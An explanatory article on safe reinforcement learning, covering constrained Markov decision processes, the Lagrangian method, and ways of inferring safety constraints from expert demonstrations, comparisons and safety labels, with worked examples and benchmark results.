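# Learning safety constraints from human feedback and language models for reinforcement learning agents

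## Reinforcement learning when the safety rule cannot be written down

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a number called the reward and arrives in a new state. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one full run, and a segment is a contiguous piece of a trajectory. Training adjusts the policy, usually a neural network, so that the return, the total reward over a run, increases on average.

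An agent that learns this way will try dangerous actions along with useful ones, and it will keep any dangerous habit that earns it reward. Safe reinforcement learning deals with this problem. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, defines safety as "keeping risks within stated limits during learning and operation". Most work in safe reinforcement learning assumes that somebody has already written a formula for what the agent must not do, and that the algorithm has to satisfy it. A smaller body of work addresses cases where nobody has managed to write the formula, and tries to infer the limits from people's behaviour, judgements or instructions.

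### The constrained Markov decision process

Both kinds of work mostly share one mathematical model. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and a reward function. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds two things. One is a cost function c(s, a), which scores how unsafe it is to take action a in state s. The other is a cost threshold d. Write R(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π and C(π) for its expected total cost, where "expected" means the average over many runs. The agent's problem is then to

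maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed that the field adopt constrained reinforcement learning as its standard, keeping cost separate from reward instead of subtracting points for collisions. The main argument was that a designer who subtracts points has to choose the size of the penalty before training, and she cannot calculate which penalty would produce the level of safety she wants. If the penalty is too small, the agent behaves dangerously, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fare is high enough, reckless driving is profitable. In the constrained version, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate,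 and training adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

The Lagrangian method is the usual way of adjusting the fine. It replaces the constrained problem with the objective R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), where the weight λ, called the Lagrange multiplier, can never be negative. Training then repeats a short loop:

1. Run the current policy and record its rewards and costs.
2. Change the policy a little so as to increase reward minus λ times cost.
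3. Compare the average cost with d. If it is above d, raise λ in proportion to the excess; if it is below, lower λ, stopping at zero.

In symbols, the third step sets λ to max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d)), where η is a small step size. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) updates the policy quickly and λ slowly, so that the policy has roughly settled under one value of λ before λ changes. Implementations often train two networks alongside the policy, one to predict future reward and the other to predict future cost, as *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes.

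Ray and his co-authors combined this loop with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training algorithm. The result, PPO-Lagrangian, has become a standard point of comparison. On 18 simulated robot tasks, its average cost exceeded the limit by only 2.6% as much as that of ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, but its return was only 24% of ordinary PPO's. Constrained Policy Optimization, a competing method that solves a small constrained problem at every update, kept 78% of the return but left 59% of the excess cost. On the tasks with a four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian achieved essentially no return.

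The method also does not guarantee that the policy stays within the limit during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that the policy may break the limit while the multiplier is still adapting. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents that learn from images, reports that PPO-Lagrangian stayed close to its thresholds but kept fluctuating around them as λ changed. This is a nuisance in a simulator, but on a real robot every violation is an unsafe event.

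A threshold can be hard or soft. A hard threshold sets d = 0, which forbids violations outright because costs are never negative, so an average of zero requires zero cost in practically every run. A soft threshold sets d above zero and allows some cost. Under a hard threshold, the third step of the loop can only raise λ or leave it unchanged, because cost can never fall below the limit. Trained agents still tend to commit some violations. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, ran PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost function on seven hard-threshold tasks. Even the best run on each task broke the limit in 0 to 3.9% of time steps, depending on the task.

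### A fast policy and a slow one

A small example shows what a constraint does that a penalty cannot. Suppose an agent can choose between two policies, and the cost limit is d = 1. The fast policy has a return of 10 and a cost of 3, and the slow policy has a return of 7 and a cost of 0.5. Only the slow policy meets the limit, with a cost half the maximum allowed.

Now drop the threshold and use a fixed penalty weight w, so that each policy scores its return minus w times its cost.

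| Weight w | Fast: 10 − 3w | Slow: 7 − 0.5w | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 6.75 | fast |
| 1.0 | 7.0 | 6.5 | fast |
| 1.2 | 6.4 | 6.4 | tie |
| 1.5 | 5.5 | 6.25 | slow |
| 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | slow |

When the weight is below 1.2, the fast policy always scores higher, and above 1.2 the slow one does. The best policy under the constraint chooses between them at random before each run, driving fast with probability p, which gives an average cost of 3p + 0.5(1 − p). Setting that equal to the budget of 1 gives p = 0.2. The average reward is then 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 7 = 7.6, against 7 for driving slowly every time. No fixed weight singles out this mixture, because even at exactly 1.2 every mixture scores the same 6.4, including the one that always drives fast.

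The difficulty in this small example is general. Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *ReLOAD*, call the belief that some fixed weight will work "the scalarization fallacy". They point out that every ordinary Markov decision process has an optimal policy that involves no randomness, whereas some constrained ones can only be solved by a policy that randomises. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, construct a problem whose solution no weighted sum of rewards can induce. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example from outside reinforcement learning, in which they minimise cos(x) between 0 and π/2 while requiring sin(x) to stay under a limit between 0 and 1. The constrained solution lies inside the interval, but a fixed penalty returns only an endpoint, which is π/2 for weights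 below 1 and 0 for weights above 1.

The Lagrangian method does better than a fixed weight here, but only on average over training. If η = 0.1 and training always finds the best policy for the current λ, the fast policy is best when λ starts at zero. Its cost exceeds the limit by 2, so λ rises by 0.2 a round. Once λ has passed 1.2, the slow policy becomes best. Its cost is 0.5 under the limit, so λ falls by 0.05 a round. Each upward step takes four downward steps to undo, so in the long run the agent trains on the fast policy one round in five. That is the right mixture when averaged over training, but the policy left when training stops is either the fast one or the slow one.

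Moskovitz and colleagues saw this when they trained a simulated walking figure to move while keeping its height under a limit. The results looked stable when averaged over several training runs, but within a single run the figure swung between walking normally and lying on the ground. They changed the update rule so that the final policy settles too. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead keep updating λ after training, while the agent acts, and give the policy its current value as an input. In the driving example, the agent would keep switching between fast and slow driving in the right proportion.

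The standard CMDP limits average cost, so individual runs can exceed the threshold. The mixture satisfies d = 1, yet one run in five has a cost of 3. If the cost counts collisions, lower costs in the other four runs do not help the people involved in that one. Ray and his co-authors list several stricter forms, such as a limit on the probability that total cost exceeds some level, or a separate limit at every state.

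A stated threshold still has the advantage that, as Ramirez and colleagues argue, it is a true-or-false claim about the trained system, which others can check and dispute. A penalty weight is not a claim of this kind, and someone who lowers it to gain performance can call the change routine tuning. The advantage depends on somebody knowing both what to count as cost and how much of it to allow.

### When nobody can supply the cost function

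Driving is the standard example of a task whose safety rule is hard to write down. The reward is easy to specify, and Chirra and colleagues suggest the time taken to reach the destination. The cost function is harder because it has to cover everything a car should not do on the way, including aggressive lane changes and risky overtakes as well as collisions. Whether a lane change is aggressive depends on the gap, the closing speed, and whether the driver behind has to brake. A gap that is comfortable in slow city traffic may be alarming on a motorway, so a formula that handled one case would need revising for the other. Two careful engineers could also write different formulas, each accurately describing its author's judgement. Even a good formula may require a lot of computation, because it has to take in every neighbouring vehicle and pedestrian, and a detailed simulator would have to evaluate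 it repeatedly.

Critics of the constrained approach therefore object that if errors in a hand-written reward lead to unsafe agents, errors in a hand-written cost function will too, so constraints only move the problem. Ray and his co-authors accepted that constrained methods typically need someone to specify a cost function. But they replied that techniques for learning rewards from human data can learn cost functions just as well, and that keeping the cost function separate from the reward might even help. A reward learned for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another, whereas a learned rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building. They offered this as a conjecture in 2019, and the later inference methods depend on it.

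The threshold d may also be unknown. Chirra and colleagues assume that it is a known limit on acceptable risk, set in advance, and infer only the cost function. That is reasonable when cost has natural units, such as collisions per thousand trips. It is harder to defend when the cost is a neural network's score, because a limit of 25 means nothing until someone has fixed the scale. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, treat both the cost function and the threshold as unknown. They set the threshold at zero and train the cost function so that unsafe trajectories score above zero and safe ones score at or below it. A person who calls a trajectory unsafe has already applied her own limit, and they try to infer that limit from her answers so that she doesn't have to give a number.

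When a safety rule cannbe written as a formula, an agent can learn it from five sources of evidence. Expert demonstrations reveal limits when experts avoid shortcuts that would earn more reward. Safety labels are yes-or-no judgements of whether a state, segment or trajectory was safe. In comparisons, people judge only which of two behaviours was safer, which is often easier. In a takeover, a person takes control from the agent during training, and both the timing and the substituted action provide evidence about what is safe. Rules written in ordinary language can also be used if a language model can turn them into costs or limits that apply to the agent's situation.

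### Test beds and the comparison with an oracle

Much of the evidence on learned safety rules comes from simulation, often from one of two test beds. The first is *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a successor to OpenAI's Safety Gym. Its robots include Point, which turns and moves on a flat plane, Car, which has two driven wheels, and the four-legged Doggo. In the Goal task, the robot moves to a series of target positions, and in Push it moves a box to them. In Button it presses whichever button is lit, and in Circle it earns reward by circling without crossing a boundary. Velocity tasks reward simulated walkers for moving fast but limit their speed.

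The robot has to avoid hazards (marked areas on the ground), vases (fragile objects), pillars (fixed obstacles) and gremlins (moving obstacles). In the original Safety Gym, the default cost is 1 for each time step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. Ray and his co-authors set the threshold at a total cost of 25 for a run of 1,000 steps, so a robot can meet it with unsafe interactions in up to 2.5% of steps. Later papers use different thresholds. For Goal tasks, Li, Ruan and Geng use 20 and Chirra and colleagues use 40, so a robot with a cost of 30 would meet only the second threshold.

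*MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) presents a driving simulator that assembles roads at random from blocks such as curves, roundabouts and intersections, or imports them from recorded traffic data. For safety experiments, it scatters traffic cones and broken-down vehicles on the road. Each crash adds 1 to the cost and the run continues, so an agent can crash several times in one run. People can also drive the simulated car with a keyboard, joystick or steering wheel, which makes the simulator convenient for studying human takeovers. Its traffic includes no pedestrians or cyclists, which is a serious limitation for research on urban driving.

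The same paper compares fixed penalties with the Lagrangian method on unfamiliar roads, with a cost limit of 1. With soft actor-critic, another standard training algorithm, the fixed-penalty agent reached its destination in 80% of runs at an average cost of 3.38, while the Lagrangian agent arrived in 71% of runs at a cost of 1.90. With PPO, the Lagrangian agent did better on both measures, arriving in 48% of runs against 21%, at a cost of 1.82 against 3.33. The Lagrangian method lowered the cost with both algorithms, but neither Lagrangian agent met the limit on roads it had not trained on. Li, Peng and colleagues also found that PPO agents trained on few roads could have a low cost in training and a high one in testing. Those agents had the true cost function, and a learned one adds its own errors to the gap between training and testing.

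Researchers usually check a learned cost function in a test bed that already has a cost function, which they hide from the method under test. The method trains on feedback alone, and the researchers then score its behaviour with the hidden function. They compare it with an agent trained on the true cost, usually by PPO-Lagrangian, which Li, Ruan and Geng call an oracle in their tables. Chirra and colleagues say that the aim is to match such an agent, not to beat it. They compare the agent's best run with the average of their own method's runs, which makes the test harder to pass. A match means little unless both return and cost are close, because an agent that barely moves can have a lower cost than the oracle and still be useless.

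The oracle is sometimes a weak reference point. In the Push task of Li, Ruan and Geng, the oracle's average cost was 36.17, above the limit of 35. In one swimming task of Chirra and colleagues, the oracle's best run broke the limit in 3.9% of time steps, while their agent, which never saw the true cost, did so in 0.01%. A more basic problem is that the comparison needs an environment whose safety rule is already written down. In the experiments of Chirra and colleagues, a script that uses this rule gives the feedback instead of a person, so matching the oracle means recovering a known formula from error-free answers. For a risky overtake, there is no such formula to score the agent against, and the people giving the answers may disagree.

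## Inferring limits from expert demonstrations

Experts who obey a safety rule often give up reward to do so, and the reward they give up is evidence of the rule. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an agent that can reach a goal by either of two bridges and earns more the sooner it arrives. The lower bridge is quicker in the simulator, but in the real world a lion sits on it, so the expert, who knows about the lion, takes the upper bridge. An agent trained only in the simulator would walk into the lion, but one that had also watched the expert could conclude that the lower bridge is off limits, even without knowing why.

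Supporters of this approach argue that most tasks have the form "do this task while not doing these other things", and that people only need to supply the second part by example. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) gives the example of power networks, which human operators have long kept safe but not always run efficiently. An agent that imitated the operators would copy their inefficiency along with their caution, but if it could extract only the limits they observe, it could look for a better policy within them.

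### Which rule makes the detour likely

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a calculation. They assume that the learner knows the reward, and that experts pursue it well but not perfectly. The probability of a trajectory τ then rises exponentially with its total reward R(τ), unless the trajectory breaks a rule:

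P(τ) = exp(βR(τ)) / Z if τ breaks no rule, and 0 if it does.

The number β describes how closely experts stick to the best option. Z is the sum of exp(βR) over all permitted trajectories, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Forbidding a trajectory removes its term from Z, which makes the remaining trajectories more likely. The rule that best explains the demonstrations is therefore the one that removes the most probability without forbidding anything an expert did.

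Suppose an agent on a grid has to cross a river to a point directly opposite. The nearest bridge gets it there in four steps, the next in six and the farthest in eight. These are the only routes. Each step gives a reward of −1, and β is 1. Three experts all take the eight-step route.

| Forbidden bridges | Chance that one expert takes eight steps | Chance that all three do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 0.0004% |
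| Six-step only | 1.8% | 0.0006% |
| Four-step only | 11.9% | 0.17% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm adds one rule at a time, always choosing the one that removes the most remaining probability. Here it would forbid the four-step bridge and then the six-step bridge. It could not forbid the third bridge because the experts used it.

If the example also had a fourth bridge that took ten steps, it would be the longest route, so it would be unsurprising that none of the experts used it. Yet with the two short bridges already forbidden, forbidding this one too would raise the probability of the three demonstrations from 68% to 100%. Maximising likelihood alone would always mean forbidding everything the experts did not do. Scobee and Sastry therefore stop adding rules once a new one barely improves the match between predicted and observed behaviour, measured by Kullback-Leibler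 divergence. In the bridge example, each of the two correct rules improves the match by about 2, and the false rule against the fourth bridge improves it by 0.13. The threshold of 0.1 they used in their own experiments would therefore accept the false rule.

They tested the algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations. The rules it found were correct, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. Because the goal was in the bottom-right corner, no sensible agent would have made that move even if it were allowed, so the demonstrations contained no evidence of the ban. They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm inferred from these paths that there was an obstacle in the middle of the room, but it missed some of the obstacle's cells and wrongly marked three cells of free floor.

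The method requires every demonstration to be free of violations. If even one expert had risked crossing the four-step bridge and survived, the algorithm could not forbid that crossing.

### Replacing the list of rules with a neural network

A robot with continuous joint angles has too many states for an algorithm to consider them one at a time. Anwar and colleagues replaced the list of rules with a neural network that takes a state and an action and outputs a number between 0 and 1, near 1 if the action is allowed and near 0 if it is forbidden. Training alternates between the policy and this network:

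1. Use 1 minus the network's output as a cost, and train a policy with the Lagrangian method under a very small threshold.
2. Run the policy and collect its trajectories.
3. Adjust the network so that its output rises on the experts' steps and falls on the agent's.
4. Return to the first step, and stop when the agent behaves like the experts.

An extra term in the third step pushes all outputs towards 1, so that the network forbids only what is necessary. On the river grid, the agent would take the four-step bridge in the first round, and the network would learn to forbid it. The same would happen with the six-step bridge in the second round, and in the third the agent would cross where the experts do. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes this alternation as the core of the field. The field is called inverse constrained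 reinforcement learning because it works backwards from behaviour to constraints.

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant, which earn reward for covering distance. Both move backwards more easily than forwards, so a hidden rule forbade them from going more than three units behind the start. The method matched the expert on reward and violations. A variant of generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a network learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's, did equally well.

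The difference between the methods appeared when the constraints learned from Ant were reused on two other robots, a simple Point robot with a different task and an Ant with two legs disabled. Only the constraints from the alternating method let the new robots reach expert-level reward. Those from the GAIL variant and from a plain classifier prevented all violations, but the robots got less reward than ones that ignored the rule, apparently because these constraints forbade far too much.

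A rule that marks a fixed line on the ground is the same for every robot, but rules about motion transfer less easily. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that the inferred constraint is the set of states from which failure has become unavoidable, which is larger than the set of failures. A car heading towards a wall at 100 km/h from 20 metres away has not hit anything yet, but a careful driver never gets into that position. The size of this set depends on the brakes, so a constraint learned from a sports car would be too lax for a loaded lorry.

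### Forbidden or merely unrewarding

All of these methods require the learner to know what the experts were trying to achieve. Suppose the learner does not know the reward, and the experts on the river grid enjoy the view from the farthest bridge as much as earning 10 points. The same formula then gives the eight-step route a probability of 99.7% even with nothing forbidden. A ban on the other bridges and a preference for the view therefore explain the demonstrations almost equally well.

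The two inferences lead to different behavior when the task changes. Suppose the errand becomes urgent and the penalty per step rises from 1 point to 3. The eight-step route then loses 12 more points than the four-step one, which outweighs the 10 points for the view. An agent that had inferred a taste for the view would now take the shortest bridge despite the lion, while one that had inferred a ban would still take the longer route.

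*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and colleagues, 2022) notes that methods in this field generally assume observable rewards for this reason. It also shows that three different constraints can explain the same path even when the reward is known. The methods usually prefer the smallest constraint that fits. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) points out that a kitchen robot should not break plates whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Demonstrations of several tasks help because they show more of what is permitted, which leaves fewer constraints that could explain all of them.

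### Mixing safe demonstrators

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduce Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL) in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*. The demonstrators' rewards can be unknown and different, as long as all the demonstrators obey the same limits. CoCoRL describes each demonstrator by average feature counts. A feature is something measurable, such as speeding, and its count is how much of it the demonstrator accumulates in an average run, with later steps counting for less. The main assumption is that costs are linear, meaning that each is a weighted sum of the features, but the weights and thresholds can be unknown.

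One safe driver might average 2 seconds of speeding and 6 seconds of tailgating, and another 6 seconds of speeding and 2 of tailgating. If later steps aren't discounted, a policy that averages 4 seconds of each has a cost exactly halfway between theirs, however the cost weights the two behaviors. Since both drivers are within the limit, the policy must be too. The same holds for any mixture of safe demonstrators. CoCoRL computes the boundary of the set of mixtures and uses it as the constraint in a new CMDP, which an ordinary algorithm can solve for any reward. The demonstrators must be safe but needn't be good at their tasks.

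Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions. This makes the method very conservative. CoCoRL would exclude a driver who never speeds and never follows closely, because she is not a mixture of the two drivers above and the method includes no assumption that less speeding is safer.

Lindner and colleagues first tested CoCoRL on 10-by-10 grids with 20 goals and 10 cells that the agent could visit only a limited number of times. Across 100 random seeds, CoCoRL consistently returned safe policies, including when the researchers moved the goals or changed how reliably the agent's moves worked. They compared it with three versions of inverse reinforcement learning, which explains behaviour by inferring a reward instead of a constraint. None of the three learned safe policies, not even the one given the demonstrators' true rewards.

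The second test was a simulated four-way intersection. In one variant, CoCoRL learned from cars turning left and right and then had to drive straight. In another, it learned among defensive drivers and then had to drive among aggressive ones. It stayed safe in both and earned high returns once it had about 200 demonstrations. The inverse reinforcement learning policies mostly avoided crashes, but they didn't keep to speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the reward.

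Two details make the driving result less impressive. The demonstrations came from simulated drivers optimised under the hidden constraints, not from people. When the safe set was small, the optimiser sometimes found no policy inside it, so the car defaulted to waiting in front of the intersection, which earned no reward. The researchers had supplied that fallback, and it would not be safe on every road.

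The linearity assumption also limits what CoCoRL can learn. Suppose the danger is following closely at high speed. A driver who speeds for 5 seconds and then follows closely for 5 seconds has the same feature counts as one who does both at once for 5 seconds, so CoCoRL cannot distinguish them. Adding a feature for doing both at once would solve this, but somebody would have to know in advance that the combination matters, which is part of what the demonstrations were supposed to show.

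In a small environment with finitely many states, each state-action pair can be its own feature, so the assumption isn't restrictive in principle. In practice, more features require more demonstrations. The proof that CoCoRL eventually finds the best safe policy relies on demonstrations that reach the corners of the true safe set. With n constraints and d features, the possible number of corners grows roughly as n to the power d/2. For five constraints, that is about 3,000 corners with ten features and about 10 million with twenty.

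### Whether the constraint has to be separate

Hugessen and colleagues argue that the standard alternation is needlessly complicated. It solves three nested problems, one each for the cost function, the Lagrange multiplier λ and the policy. The cost affects the agent only after being multiplied by λ, and the cost function is also learned, so the network could learn a cost that already has the right scale. They prove that λ is redundant whenever the set of possible cost functions includes every positive multiple of its members. Removing λ leaves ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, in which the unknown part of the reward is a penalty.

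They compared the two approaches on five simulated robots, mostly with limits on position. They measured the reward earned up to the first violation and the share of runs that contained a violation. Their simplest version had fewer violations than a standard implementation of Anwar and colleagues' method on almost every summary statistic. With three modifications, it also earned significantly more reward. The most useful modification replaced a hard cap on the learned costs with a term that pulls the cost of the experts' steps towards zero. When 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrated trajectories were unsafe, the simpler method also earned more reward on average, but the difference was significant only at 20%.

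The comparison is imperfect because the two methods used different underlying training algorithms and results varied widely between runs. Hugessen and colleagues say they cannot conclude that inverse reinforcement learning is better in all cases.

Hugessen and colleagues' result seems to contradict that of Lindner and colleagues, who prove that there may be no single penalty that explains experts on two different tasks, even when both rewards are known. But the two groups use the penalty differently. Lindner and colleagues added a penalty of fixed size to a new reward in their baselines, and they suspect that the size was wrong for it. Hugessen and colleagues would turn the learned penalty back into a constraint and fit a new λ for each task. They also argue that a fixed penalty can solve a constrained problem exactly if the right λ is known in advance, but the earlier example of fast and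 slow driving is a counterexample. The counterexample matters for a limit that allows some cost, but hardly matters for a fixed boundary that the robot must never cross.

In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare inferring a correction to the reward with inferring a constraint. They find that the correction needs less data but may fail to keep the agent safe in a new environment, where a constraint does better. Correcting the reward, the simpler method, is therefore a reasonable choice when the agent will work in the same environment as the experts, and the reason to infer a separate constraint is to reuse it in other environments.

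### Learning without an explicit rule, or from bad examples

Two methods from 2026 relax different parts of this set-up. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) still assumes safe experts and a known reward but does not try to recover a constraint. Its algorithm, SafeQIL, trains a network to estimate how likely it is that a state belongs among the demonstrated ones. The agent receives mostly the task reward in familiar states and mostly a penalty in unfamiliar ones, and the penalty grows as the state looks less familiar. The algorithm also discourages the agent from valuing an action in an unfamiliar state more highly than a comparable demonstrated action, so an agent that strays has an incentive to return to familiar states.

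The SafeQIL experiments used 40 human keyboard demonstrations for each of four Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The table gives average reward and then average cost for SafeQIL, unconstrained soft actor-critic, the human demonstrator, and VICRL, an earlier method that infers a probability distribution over constraints.

| Task | No constraint | VICRL | SafeQIL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 27.5 / 49.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 11.4 / 0 |
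| Point Circle | 58.8 / 392.2 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Car Button | 19.5 / 299.3 | −14.1 / 34.7 | −3.8 / 70.1 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Car Push | 1.5 / 245.4 | −9.1 / 55.8 | −0.6 / 57.2 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL had a lower cost than the unconstrained agent on all four tasks. VICRL's cost was lower still on three of them, but on the two Car tasks it lost so much reward that it was of little use. Neither came close to the human, who incurred no cost and got more reward than SafeQIL on three tasks. Removing the limit on the value of unfamiliar actions lowered SafeQIL's average cost on the Goal task from 34.2 to 29.0, but made the cost vary about five times as much between training runs. SafeQIL also treats whatever nobody demonstrated as probably unsafe, which is a weaker form of the conclusion that Scobee and Sastry set out to avoid.

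*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) learns from a small set of "non-preferred" trajectories, which achieve the task but break the rules badly, such as recordings of drivers running red lights. It also uses a large set of successful trajectories that range from safe to unsafe. The learner receives no rewards or costs and never acts in the environment during training. The algorithm fits a cost function under which a non-preferred trajectory is likely to have a higher cost than one drawn from the mixed set. Some of these comparisons are wrong, because the mixed set also contains dangerous trajectories, but they are correct on average. The policy then imitates the mixed set while avoiding actions with a high predicted cost.

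Across six simulated tasks, Burnwal and colleagues report that OSIL was nearly 2.8 times as safe as the best competing method, with costs comparable to those of an oracle. On a circling task, performance declined gradually as they reduced the number of non-preferred trajectories from 50 to 5. OSIL also needs many successful trajectories to imitate, which it cannot produce itself.

A bad trajectory may contain only a few bad moments. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) addresses this with multiple instance learning, which learns about individual items from labels on whole groups. Each group consists of steps, and the algorithm learns to predict which states and actions are risky. Both methods still need a person to pick out the bad trajectories, which amounts to giving safety labels but can take much less effort than demonstrating the task well.

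## Learning a cost from safe and unsafe labels

The main argument for learning a cost function from safety labels is that people can recognise unsafe behaviour even when they can't demonstrate the task or write a formula for safety. A passenger who has never learned to drive, for example, can watch a recording of an overtake and tell that it was too close. Demonstrations are often hard to get, and Chirra and colleagues point to tasks where the robot's body differs from a person's. A person who can't show a four-legged robot which torques to apply at its joints can still see that it has walked into a vase. Labels also cover the agent's own mistakes, many of which no expert would make.

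A person can also take the circumstances into account. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) gives the example of a car leaving its lane, which may be fine at low speed to avoid a pothole but would not be at high speed on a clear road.

The drawback is that a label carries very little information. Labelling a run of 1,000 steps unsafe doesn't show which steps were the problem. Working that out is called credit assignment. The person could label each step instead, but that would take 1,000 judgements for a single run.

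### Giving every state its segment's label

The algorithm of Chirra and colleagues, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), tries to get by with fewer judgements. It assumes a known cost threshold and repeats five steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Pick out the trajectories that contain enough unfamiliar states.
3. Show each of these to the evaluator, the person or program that supplies the judgements. The evaluator sees the whole trajectory and then labels it segment by segment, calling a segment unsafe if any state in it was unsafe.
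4. Train a neural network on all the labels so far to estimate the probability that a given action in a given state is safe.
5. Charge a cost of 1 wherever that probability is below a half, and improve the policy with PPO-Lagrangian.

The rule in the third step is strict because evaluators would be more likely to contradict each other if they had to decide how many unsafe moments were too many. Chirra and colleagues also chose yes-or-no labels over numerical ratings for consistency.

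The fourth step is where credit assignment comes in. A segment is safe only if every step in it is safe, so the natural estimate multiplies the probabilities for its k steps:

P(segment is safe) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ.

The exact likelihood method would adjust the network until these products fit the labels, but over long segments the product shrinks toward zero. If the network gives each of 1,000 steps a 99% chance of being safe, the whole segment's chance of being safe is 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about 0.00004. The network then already predicts an unsafe label with near certainty, so it learns almost nothing from receiving one. When Chirra and colleagues tried this method, the gradients (the quantities that determine how training changes the network) quickly vanished or exploded.

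RLSF therefore substitutes a surrogate loss. It copies each segment's label onto all of its states and trains the network to classify states one at a time. In the formula for unsafe segments, this replaces the probability that at least one step is unsafe, 1 − p₁p₂…pₖ, with the probability that every step is, (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ).

The surrogate loss gives every state the label of its segment, even though most unsafe segments also contain safe states. This can still work because any segment containing an unsafe state is labelled unsafe, so unsafe states receive only unsafe labels, while safe states receive a mixture. Chirra and colleagues also prove that the surrogate loss is never smaller than the exact loss, so a network with a low surrogate loss also has a low exact loss.

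### Why the mistakes run towards caution

The network minimises the surrogate loss when its estimate for each state equals the share of that state's appearances that fell in safe segments. Here are three states from an imaginary robot's labelled runs:

| State | Times in safe segments | Times in unsafe segments | Score | Learned cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 45 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
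| Floor beside a hazard | 5 | 20 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Inside the hazard | 0 | 25 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The floor beside the hazard is safe, but a robot there has usually just left the hazard or is about to enter it. Its score of 0.2 is below a half, so RLSF wrongly forbids it. In their slides on the method, Chirra and colleagues assume that each safe state receives a safe label at least once. The second row shows that once is not enough, because the cut-off at a half requires at least half of a state's labels to be safe.

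If the labels contain no errors, RLSF does not make the opposite mistake of treating an unsafe state as safe. An unsafe state never appears in a safe segment, so its score is zero and RLSF classifies it as unsafe, provided that it appears in the labelled data. The learned cost is then at least as high as the true cost everywhere, so any policy that meets the threshold on the learned cost also meets it on the true cost. The proof also assumes that the labelled data cover every state and that the network reaches the ideal scores. Human evaluators will make some errors, so the assumption of error-free labels will not hold for them.

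Longer segments make the bias worse. If 1% of steps were unsafe and fell at random, the other 69 steps in a safe step's 70-step segment would all be safe slightly less than half the time. At that length or longer, RLSF would forbid everything. Real violations tend to cluster, which leaves more segments entirely safe, but only one-step segments guarantee that the bias disappears.

Excess caution can also sustain itself, because an agent that wrongly regards an area as dangerous stays away from it, and the evaluator never sees the runs that would correct the error. If the agent wrongly regards an area as safe, it goes there and gets corrected. Chirra and colleagues found that policies became too conservative when training kept only about the last two rounds of labels, and they suspect that this is part of the reason. They also tried to offset the bias by raising the threshold, which improved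 performance in Car Circle. However, nobody can know in advance how large the bias is, and raising the threshold by more than that forfeits the guarantee.

Burnwal and colleagues face a similar problem in SafeMIL, where they cut bad trajectories into pieces and some of the pieces are harmless. They put many pieces into each group and compare only the groups' average costs. A few harmless pieces lower the average for a group drawn from bad trajectories, but with enough pieces, that average should still be higher than the average for a group drawn from the mixed data.

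### Choosing which runs to label

RLSF also needs fewer labels because it skips familiar behaviour, a method Chirra and colleagues call novelty sampling. The algorithm multiplies each state by a random matrix and keeps only the signs of the results, which gives similar states the same code. A state is novel if its code has not yet appeared in the labelled data, and the algorithm sends a trajectory to the evaluator if it contains at least a set number of novel states. (The paper's pseudocode reverses this test.) As the policy stabilises, it produces fewer novel trajectories, so the algorithm requests fewer labels without needing a schedule.

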